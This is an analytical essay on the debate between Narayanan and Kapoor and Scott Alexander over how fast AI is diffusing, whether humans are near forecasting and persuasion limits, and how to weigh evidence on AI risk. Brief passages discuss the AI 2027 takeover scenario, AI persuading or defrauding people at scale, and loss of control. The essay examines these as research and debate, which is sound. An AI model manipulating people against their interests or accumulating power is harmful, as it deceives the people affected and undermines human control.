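The most quoted figures come from a national survey in August 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, reported that 39.4 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Among people with jobs, 28 per cent used it for work, 24.2 per cent had done so in the past week, and 10.6 per cent used it every day. The economists estimated that AI was assisting between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all work hours, based on how many days people said they had used it and for how long.

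Many workers can use AI and still spend so few hours on it. Suppose a quarter of workers use AI in a given week, for half an hour on each of three days. That is 1.5 hours out of 40, or 3.75 per cent of their time, and slightly under 1 per cent of all workers' time. Bick and colleagues also estimated the effect on productivity. Using the median gain of 25 per cent on assisted tasks in five randomised studies, they calculated that AI would raise labour productivity across the economy by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. They cautioned that results from small experiments may not carry over to ordinary work.

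The comparison with personal computers also depends on the measure. Bick and colleagues dated each technology from its first mass-market product, the IBM PC in August 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI had reached 39.5 per cent of adults after two years, while computers had reached 20 per cent after three. But most of that lead comes from use outside work, where a free chatbot has an advantage over an expensive computer. At work, the figures were 28 per cent for AI and 25 per cent for computers.

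Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI might even be behind if one counted hours. Nobody seems to have measured the hours for 1984, but it is possible to work out what they would have to be. If a quarter of workers used a computer, they needed to spend 14 per cent of their time on it to account for 3.5 per cent of all work hours. That is 5.6 hours in a 40-hour week. Many secretaries and clerks with a computer on their desk must have used it for longer than that, and nearly half of office and administrative workers already had one to use. So computers were quite possibly ahead by this measure, even against the top of the range for AI. (The 1984 survey asked about using "a computer", so it may have included terminals connected to older machines, which would flatter the PC.)

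Alexander accepts the figures but questions whether hours are the right measure. He notes that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but Amazon still changed retailing. He adds that an official could have got a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session. Several news outlets suspected that this had happened in April 2025, though the government denied it. The tariff example is strong, since one short conversation can affect a whole economy if the right person has it. The Amazon example is weaker. Customers need only a few minutes because the company spent years building warehouses and delivery networks, and that slow build-out is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of diffusion.

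### Two surveys of doctors

The camps also quote very different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. Alexander wrote in 2025 that a study had found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys asked different people different questions, and neither camp described its own survey quite correctly.

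The 76 per cent matches a poll by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. According to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The figure is therefore a share of users. If half of all doctors had been users, it would have represented 38 per cent of doctors. The poll did find serious uses, with more than 60 per cent of respondents checking drug interactions and over half getting help with diagnosis. 97 per cent said they did something to check the answers.

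The 12 per cent figure comes from the American Medical Association's *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), which covers a much broader sample. But the category was "assistive diagnosis", with no mention of chatbots or second opinions, so a doctor whose scanner came with software to flag suspicious shadows could have ticked it.

| | Fierce Healthcare and Sermo | American Medical Association |
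|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Just over 100 doctors who already used general-purpose language models | 1,183 practising doctors |
| What they reported | Using such models in clinical decisions | Which of 15 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice |
| Result | 76% | 12% for assistive diagnosis |
| How a camp described it | 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion |

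The wording of the second survey may also miss what Alexander has in mind. A doctor who types a question into a phone between patients might not say they had "incorporated" this into the practice. The true share of doctors who consulted a chatbot about a patient in 2024 could be well above 12 per cent and well below 76.

The American Medical Association repeated its survey in early 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that over 80 per cent of doctors use AI professionally, but that figure combines 72 per cent who use it in at least one way with 9 per cent who aren't sure which AI tools their practice offers. The 2024 headline figure of 66 per cent had the same flaw, because it combined 48 per cent who used AI with 18 per cent who were unsure. Confirmed use therefore rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2024 and 72 per cent in 2026, growing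 much faster after 2024.

The growth was uneven. The share of doctors using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13 to 39 per cent, while the share using it for assistive diagnosis rose from 12 to 17 per cent. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow diffusion where mistakes are costly, but only if reading a summary counts as low-stakes work. A doctor who reads an AI summary of the recommended treatment and then prescribes it has used AI in making the decision.

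### The surveys of 2026

Bick, Blandin and Deming have continued their survey every quarter. The current version of their data, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, puts adult use at 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, revised from the original 39.4, and at 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure reach, so a person who asks for a recipe once a month and a programmer who works with AI all day each count as one user.

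Other series from the same survey measure intensity of use. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent over the same period. The share of work hours it assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, and the share of hours people said it saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent. If weekly users work average hours, they now use AI for about 16 per cent of their working time, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

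The 6.3 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier range of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours* that the new series gives the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound. The midpoint of the old range is 2 per cent, about half the new series' starting figure. Roughly half of the apparent rise since the first paper therefore comes from revised estimates, and the rest from real growth.

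Measures of diffusion also depend on how often people use AI. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record high* (2026) reports a February Gallup poll in which half of employed adults used AI at work, 28 per cent at least a few times a week and 13 per cent daily. Surveys don't fully agree even on how many people use it at all. The Washington Times (2026) reported an October 2025 Federal Reserve survey of households that found only one worker in four using generative AI on the job.

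The figures for firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three results from late 2025: 18 per cent from a Census Bureau survey of firms, 41 per cent from the survey of workers by Bick and colleagues, and 78 per cent from a survey of executives. TechInformed explains that the 78 per cent figure is the share of the labour force who work at firms that have adopted AI. Larger employers therefore carry more weight in it, whereas each firm counts once in the Census figure.

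Firm size explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when larger firms count for more. The rest of the gap, from 32 to 78 per cent, must come from other differences, such as who answers and how much use they think worth mentioning. The Census rate has also been fairly flat, staying between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

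Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked nearly 14,000 workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI. But among the workers who do a given task, the share using AI for it never exceeds 70 per cent, and it exceeds 50 per cent for fewer than 3 per cent of tasks. A column on the same research, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that use ranges from about 87 per cent of computer and information research scientists to 10 per cent of licensed practical nurses. Among medical secretaries, 17 per cent use AI, although a common method of predicting use from what AI can do gives 61 per cent.

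Each camp could find support in these results. Among medical secretaries, whose job is full of private records, there is a large gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Research scientists, the occupation most like the staff of an AI laboratory, are at the top of the list.

Chat logs, the other main source on types of use, cover only people who use AI, and it is hard to tell a user's job from them. Bick and colleagues found that researchers had classified more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 per cent of workers. Many of these users were probably writing reports or legal documents. A study of chat logs could therefore show that AI helps with a lot of editing without showing whether it has changed the practice of law.

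| Measure | Latest figure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | Reach |
| Workers who use AI daily | 13% | Habit |
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% | Intensity |
| Work hours that users say it saves | 2.2% | Effect on work, by their own estimate |
| Tasks for which over half of workers use it | Under 3% | Depth |
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | Uptake by organisations |

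None of these shows whether firms have reorganised themselves as the electrified factories did, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by the last stage.

### What is left to disagree about?

Much of the disagreement about the present disappears once people say which measure of diffusion they are using. Both camps can accept that AI reached most adults faster than the computer did and that it still assists only a sixteenth of work hours. Alexander quoted the 2024 figures from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay and disputed only how to interpret them.

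The camps still disagree about where the curve is going. If assisted hours keep growing by the same proportion each year, as they would near the bottom of an S-curve, AI will assist half of all work in the mid-2030s. If they keep growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will take until about 2060. Two years of survey data cannot rule out either path. Alexander expects use to rise quickly, and wrote that his own adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. Narayanan and Kapoor think the easy adoption comes first, because curious people try a free product within weeks, but changing a hospital's procedures or a country's liability law can take decades.

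The disagreement about whose adoption counts is harder to settle with surveys like these. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 people in the United States, out of roughly 160 million workers. If AI took over every hour of their work, the national share of assisted hours would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for any survey to detect. Yet the fast-takeover camp is watching for this event, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic matters more to that camp than anything in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that estimate without changing their view of how fast the rest of society will adapt.

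## Why did one prediction about human limits get read in two ways?

Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction about human ability, Alexander attacked it, and they answered that he had missed the point. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they call this exchange the best illustration of how hard it is to talk across worldviews. They read his reply several times and still could not tell exactly where they disagreed with him.

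### The prediction

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that computers beat people at chess because chess rewards speed, which few real tasks do. They think people already perform many other tasks about as well as anything could, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

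Their confidence that people can control AI rests partly on this prediction, especially the part about persuasion. They admit that the prediction needs more precision. They did not know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (A badly calibrated forecaster might say "80 per cent" about events that happen only 60 per cent of the time.)

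### Alexander's reply

Alexander agreed that some error is irreducible. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he asked why the limit should be exactly where people happen to be now.

Part of his answer is that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody gained anything from getting the best possible score in a forecasting contest. It would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the highest possible skill.

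Alexander argues, mostly from history, that no field has a single human level, because the best person in a city of a million will usually beat the best person in a village of 100. Tools and methods then raise the record further. The baseball player Mark McGwire, who used steroids, outperformed Ty Cobb, who didn't. Forecasting improved in a similar way within one lifetime. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it around 1985 and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone looking for the limit would have guessed too low by pointing to professional pundits in 1980, single superforecasters in 2010, or teams of superforecasters without software in 2020.

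A reader's comment under the post rightly objects that records can keep falling and still approach a limit. If one generation of runners takes four seconds off the record for the mile, the next takes off two, the next takes off one, and so on, the total will never exceed eight seconds. Alexander's argument doesn't rule this out for forecasting. He concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the example well, that there may not be much room to improve, and, in a footnote, that people might already be at the limit. He denies only that they have given much evidence for such a limit.

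### The rejoinder

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had taken "human ability" to mean what biology gives people, although the relevant section of their essay is headed "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology". They asked whether he thought they would expect a savanna-dweller brought to the present to predict elections. In their view, people are capable because they have mastered their tools, including AI, so advances in AI will often improve human forecasting along with AI forecasting. Alexander had presented the rise in human performance as a refutation of their thesis, but they consider it central to the thesis.

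They also explained why they expect AI to gain no decisive lead. A chess program wins by doing far more calculation than a person can. But they say forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so a trained team with relatively simple software can extract almost all the useful information from the data.

Neither side read the other quite fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise Alexander's reply as being about biological limits and quote his passage on the savanna, but that passage ends a discussion mostly about talent, tools and methods. Alexander even credits them with correctly identifying teams with simple tools as the state of the art. He treats their limit as a fixed level of skill, although they explain in the pages before the prediction that human ability grows with technology. Their wording made this mistake easy because they wrote that human performance is "essentially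 near that limit" without adding that the limit moves.

Alexander's historical argument still holds after the correction. If well-informed people in 1980 and 2010 would have wrongly believed that the methods of their day got nearly everything out of the data, Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to trust the same belief in 2025. Their point about computational structure is one such reason, but they offer no measurements to support it.

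### Which humans?

The prediction compares AI working alone with people, and the exchange contains at least three ideas of what the people have to work with.

| AI alone compared with | Who makes the comparison | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| An unaided human | Alexander, in the savanna argument | No, since both sides think unaided people fall well short of the limit |
| Trained humans with simple tools | Narayanan and Kapoor, in the wording of the prediction; Alexander, in the historical argument | Yes |
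| Trained humans with current AI | Narayanan and Kapoor, in their general account of human ability | Yes, but AI can hardly win |

AI can hardly win the last comparison, because people with access to the best forecasting system could copy its answers and tie with it. On this broad reading of human ability, the prediction is nearly true by definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor cannot mean this in every case, because they count chess as a game in which AI has far surpassed people, even though a chess player can also copy a program's moves. They say that the human in a human-AI chess team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. This suggests a more useful, falsifiable version of the broad reading, which is that people working with AI will forecast better than AI alone.

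There is some early evidence against it. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 35 people forecasting alone had an average error score of 14.7, compared with 5.5 for the AI baseline (lower is better). Another 24 people, who largely followed their AI tool, scored 10.4. Nine people who used AI only to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than those without AI. The groups are small, especially the last, but the results suggest that people do not reliably copy a better forecaster even when they can. Still, AI seems to help people on the whole. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made human forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident.

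### What counts as irreducible

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, on the information available, an event has probability p, and a forecaster says f. The score to expect is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

A skilled forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by forecasting f = p. The second term is the irreducible error, which no amount of skill can remove.

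More information can reduce irreducible error, though. If sitting mayors win 70 per cent of a set of elections and nothing else is known about the races, the best forecast for each is 70 per cent, and the average score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A new poll might then divide the elections into two equal groups, in which the mayors win 90 and 50 per cent of the time. A forecaster who uses the poll can expect to average 0.09 in one group and 0.25 in the other, or 0.17 overall, while one who keeps saying 70 per cent will still average 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that irreducible error isn't fixed for all time, and that better polling leads to better forecasts.

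The meaning of "available" is less clear. It could cover everything anyone has published, or only what a forecaster has time to read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, a system from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He now thinks that people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do.

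If he is right, speed matters in forecasting because it lets a system read more. The contrast with chess then looks weaker, and a human team could reach its own limit and still fall well short of the machine's. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the team should use AI to do the reading. But a system that reads Amharic election returns is hardly a simple automated tool, so this answer moves the comparison from the second row of the table to the third.

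### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus has run the most direct comparison. For its tournament in early 2026, Metaculus had 173 AI forecasting systems, or bots, answer 297 questions about events in the following months. Ten professional forecasters, whom the site calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten Pros, combined those of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, and scored the two teams against each other. A negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest season:

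| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When the essay came out in April 2025, the Pros were far ahead of the bots. In both 2026 tournaments, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and four of them did in summer.

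The same bot can look excellent or mediocre depending on the people it is compared with. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in a public spring competition, in the top 3 per cent of 1,130 people. But most of those people answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place was below the middle.

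ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, but it did so sooner. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were all statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

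The human forecasters in this comparison are a weaker group than the prediction described. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' answers date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas trials have shown that teams beat individuals. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mentioned teams. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company also quotes superforecasters who think the benchmark favours AI because so many of its questions concern weather, sport and finance.

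"AI alone" is not quite accurate either, because these machines forecast with help from people. On the market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price, which is roughly the probability that other forecasters have settled on. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), calculates how much the price helps. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The institute's own test models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would score about 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, score 75.6, and Cassi's system scores 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

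### What the results mean on each reading

Taken literally, the prediction about forecasting has held so far, because it was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and matching them does not contradict that. The prediction is also about geopolitics, whereas the tournaments mix questions about elections with others, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. In the spring tournament, the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the usual forms for questions about elections, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

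The tie with the Pros is harder to interpret. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros did this, the tournament compared AI with people using current AI. On the broad reading, Narayanan and Kapoor would then expect a tie, since better AI has helped both sides. On the narrow reading, the tie should worry them, because if the Pros needed AI to keep level with the bots, they would probably have lost with only simple tools.

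ForecastBench comes closer to testing the narrow reading, because the superforecasters answered in 2024, when AI was much less useful to forecasters. AI has matched these superforecasters, though not as a team who argued with each other and updated their forecasts.

Alexander returned to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He called it a great test case and wrote that he had thought about it longer than any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. His best guess was that the top bots were very slightly better than the top humans in finance and very slightly worse at everything else. If AI levels off now, he thinks there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI goes far beyond the best humans, he thinks people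 should expect the same in other skills. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

This test is fair only if the human side stays fixed. If the Pros start using each new system as it appears, the gap between them and the bots could stay near zero however good AI becomes. Alexander might then conclude that AI had reached a limit, when both sides had kept improving. To distinguish these two cases, a tournament would have to give the same questions to trained teams without language models, trained teams with them, and AI alone. If AI beat the teams without language models by a wide margin, the narrow prediction would be false. If the teams with language models did no better than AI alone, the people would be adding nothing, as in chess.

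### Persuasion against self-interest

Success at forecasting is poor evidence about persuasion, because the two have different kinds of limits. Chance limits forecasting, but someone who refuses to hand over their savings to a stranger does so mostly because they have good reason to refuse. So it isn't obvious that "irreducible error" describes the limit on persuasion at all, or that human persuaders are near that limit.

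Alexander replies briefly that people who had seen only their native village could not have predicted anyone as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. He doesn't discuss the condition about self-interest, which Narayanan and Kapoor call critical. Voting for a charismatic politician or buying a phone from a charismatic salesman does most people little harm, and many are glad they did it.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers often neglect the same condition. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested how well language models could persuade people. In some of its tests, participants talked with a model and then said whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake. In others, participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any AI to persuade them. The researchers said they were measuring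 what the models could do, not running a social science experiment. No result on such tests could refute the prediction under either reading of human ability. A relevant experiment would need participants with something real to lose, an AI system trying to make them lose it, and skilled human persuaders trying to do the same. Few ethics boards would allow such an experiment with large stakes.

"Against their own self-interest" is ambiguous too. It could mean that people know an action will harm them, or that it will harm them whether or not they know it. Fraud victims usually expect to gain, and the officials in *AI 2027* who give Agent-5 more power believe they are getting something valuable. If the prediction covers only people who know what they are giving up, it could be true and the takeover in *AI 2027* could still happen. If it also covers people who have been deceived, the trained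 humans in the comparison should include professional fraudsters, and their limited patience matters more, because a fraudster can keep up only so many false friendships at once, while an AI system could keep up thousands.

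## Do the camps accept the same kinds of evidence?

Two people can agree on what "persuasion" means and still disagree about whether an experiment with £20 at stake is good evidence of it. Several of the camps' disagreements are about evidence in this way, and would remain even if both sides used every word the same way.

### What the bar exam leaves out

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this result is very weak evidence of whether AI can do a lawyer's job. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law and gives much less weight to practical skills that are hard to measure in a standardised exam. Language models are good at recalling and applying what they have memorised.

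This is a problem of construct validity, whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think it affects most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A computer can easily mark a model on sorting legal requests by area of law, because each request has a right answer. Court filings are harder to mark because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating them would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. If the easiest tasks to score are usually the least important, people who judge AI by its scores will overestimate its effects.

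Narayanan and Kapoor would instead build the product, give it to professionals in realistic conditions and see how it affects their work. They say such uplift studies generally find that AI has a modest benefit and helps people more than it replaces them.

The fast-takeover camp accepts part of this. Three of its members signed the joint statement, which says AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, whatever it scores on tests. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander also says he dislikes measuring progress by the number of research papers because that number is too easy to game.

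But this camp cares most about the job of AI research, where the tests are closer to the work. Much of that job is writing code, running experiments and checking whether a number has improved, and many benchmarks involve the same tasks. A benchmark could therefore be a fairly good guide to part of what happens inside an AI company, even if it is a poor guide to the future of law firms.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) extends this reasoning in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay that Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped him research. Patel watched AI advance in fields where answers can be checked, considered what this implied for AI research, and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Kapoor and colleagues reject this kind of inference. They think that most evaluations of recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily verified answers, and that AI's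 performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind its performance on these.

Kapoor's team therefore designed a "shadow evaluation", described in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*. The team took two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference and gave an AI system each paper's research question, six days and $3,000 of computing credit. The original authors then scored one of the system's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too generously. The original authors knew the questions better than any ordinary reviewer, though they may also have preferred their own answers.

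Two other tests from October 2026 suggest that the choice of method matters less than the argument implies. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test that needs no expert opinion. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) combines the two approaches by having scientists write down in advance the conditions that a follow-up to their own work must meet. None of the 135 papers that AI agents wrote met all the conditions. Measured performance and expert judgement pointed the same way in these cases, so each camp could have reached the same conclusion from its preferred kind of test.

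Trials with professionals don't settle everything either, because the camps can use the same trial as evidence about different questions. In a footnote to his reply, Alexander mentions a study that found AI tools made programmers less productive. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this is the right kind of evidence about how useful AI is. Alexander calls the result "hilarious if true" but says it strengthens his case about adoption, because if people take up a harmful tool this fast, they will take up a good one even faster.

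### Numbers without a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting also has a problem with construct validity. Forecasters need milestones that nobody can dispute afterwards, so they often define them by narrow skills. For example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor say this performance doesn't even help predict whether AI will replace professional workers.

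They have a further objection to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- An inductive estimate comes from a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers.
- A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model, like a poker player's odds of drawing a card.
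- A subjective estimate comes from the forecaster's judgement, and other people have to rely on the forecaster's track record.

Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by combining past frequencies with a physical model, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for AI. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and nobody has a model of technology and government as good as the physics of asteroids.

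The camps are left to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The AI experts also differed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

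Alexander replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a more respectable subject for probabilities. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. He accepts that AI is harder to forecast but calls this a difference of degree. The degree is large, though. The upper figure is 2.5 times the lower one for nuclear war and 48 times for the AI experts' estimates. (This comparison flatters nuclear war somewhat, because ratios between small probabilities are easily large.)

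Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact chance of every event, but one never gives a chance below 1 per cent. Each forecasts a different set of events, with chances spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of showing by the Brier score which forecaster is better.

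The number is so large mainly because the forecasters in the example answer different questions, so chance outweighs the tiny difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. Only one in a hundred of these would concern an event rare enough to tell the two forecasters apart, so a tournament devoted to such events would need only about 800. People could therefore catch a forecaster who exaggerates ordinary rare risks, but the more serious problem is that they still couldn't show that skill in forecasting those risks carries over to extinction from AI.

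Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think it may help companies make decisions. But they object to its use in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. Alexander's arguments about uncertainty don't answer this political objection. Someone might privately find a 5 per cent estimate reasonable and still think it a poor basis for banning open AI models.

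*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities on the grounds that they make forecasters accountable. This is true of forecasts about the next few years. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, had put a probability on AI progress speeding up, so they could say exactly how surprised they were by November's estimate of faster progress. The argument doesn't extend to forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to hold the forecaster accountable if it happened.

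### Asteroids, nuclear war and COVID-19

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that people don't know whether its true value is zero and could find out through research. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war, their other example, is not a speculative risk, because an analyst who puts its chance in the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly expressing uncertainty about how events will unfold, which further observation is unlikely to remove.

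Alexander thinks the distinction fails. A god who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0 or 100 per cent, just as for the asteroid. People without that knowledge could still learn facts that would greatly change their estimate, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. He adds that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly, because they worry that AI will erode social trust and nobody has a precise model of that either.

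He is right that most risks involve both kinds of uncertainty, but the distinction can still be useful. Suppose some researchers think there is an even chance that certain assumptions about AI are true, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if they are and zero if they aren't. Their overall estimate is 10 per cent, the same as the analyst's for nuclear war. Someone who multiplied probability by harm would take equal precautions against both. But research on the assumptions might change the researchers' estimate to 0 or 20 per cent, while the analyst's would probably stay near 10. So if a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to study it, but not a reason to take fewer precautions in the meantime.

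Alexander's second reply is about what to do in the meantime. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time, and doubted the worst scenarios even if they couldn't say exactly why. Alexander thinks the base-raters made the same mistake as Narayanan and Kapoor. They were so uncertain about a danger that they acted as if it were certainly absent, but ignoring a risk because nobody can measure it is also a bet.

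COVID-19 is one example, chosen with hindsight. Alexander himself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Epidemiologists also had past pandemics and a simple model of exponential growth to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no equivalent of either for AI. Alexander replies that many people in early 2020 still dismissed the danger because it depended on unproven assumptions. The example supports his warning against treating uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't show how to estimate the risk from AI.

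Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal and to adopt measures that would help whatever happens, such as early warning systems. They disagree with Alexander about burdensome measures that would have to come before the research is finished. Alexander worries most about delay, because in an outbreak that doubles every three days, waiting three weeks multiplies the cases by 128. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more that governments will restrict powerful AI to a few companies and so create a dangerous concentration of power.

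### A picture of 2035

The *AI 2027* team has a practical reason for asking what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. Alexander says his group could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI arriving by a certain date. He had to guess from their analogy with the Industrial Revolution that they meant 50 to 100 years, and he wasn't sure whether they might mean 25 or 200. He argues that even a distant crisis calls for preparation, citing antibiotic resistance and the American national debt as problems earlier generations should have tackled sooner.

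Narayanan and Kapoor use an analogy with the Industrial Revolution to explain why they don't forecast further ahead. When it began, they argue, people could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

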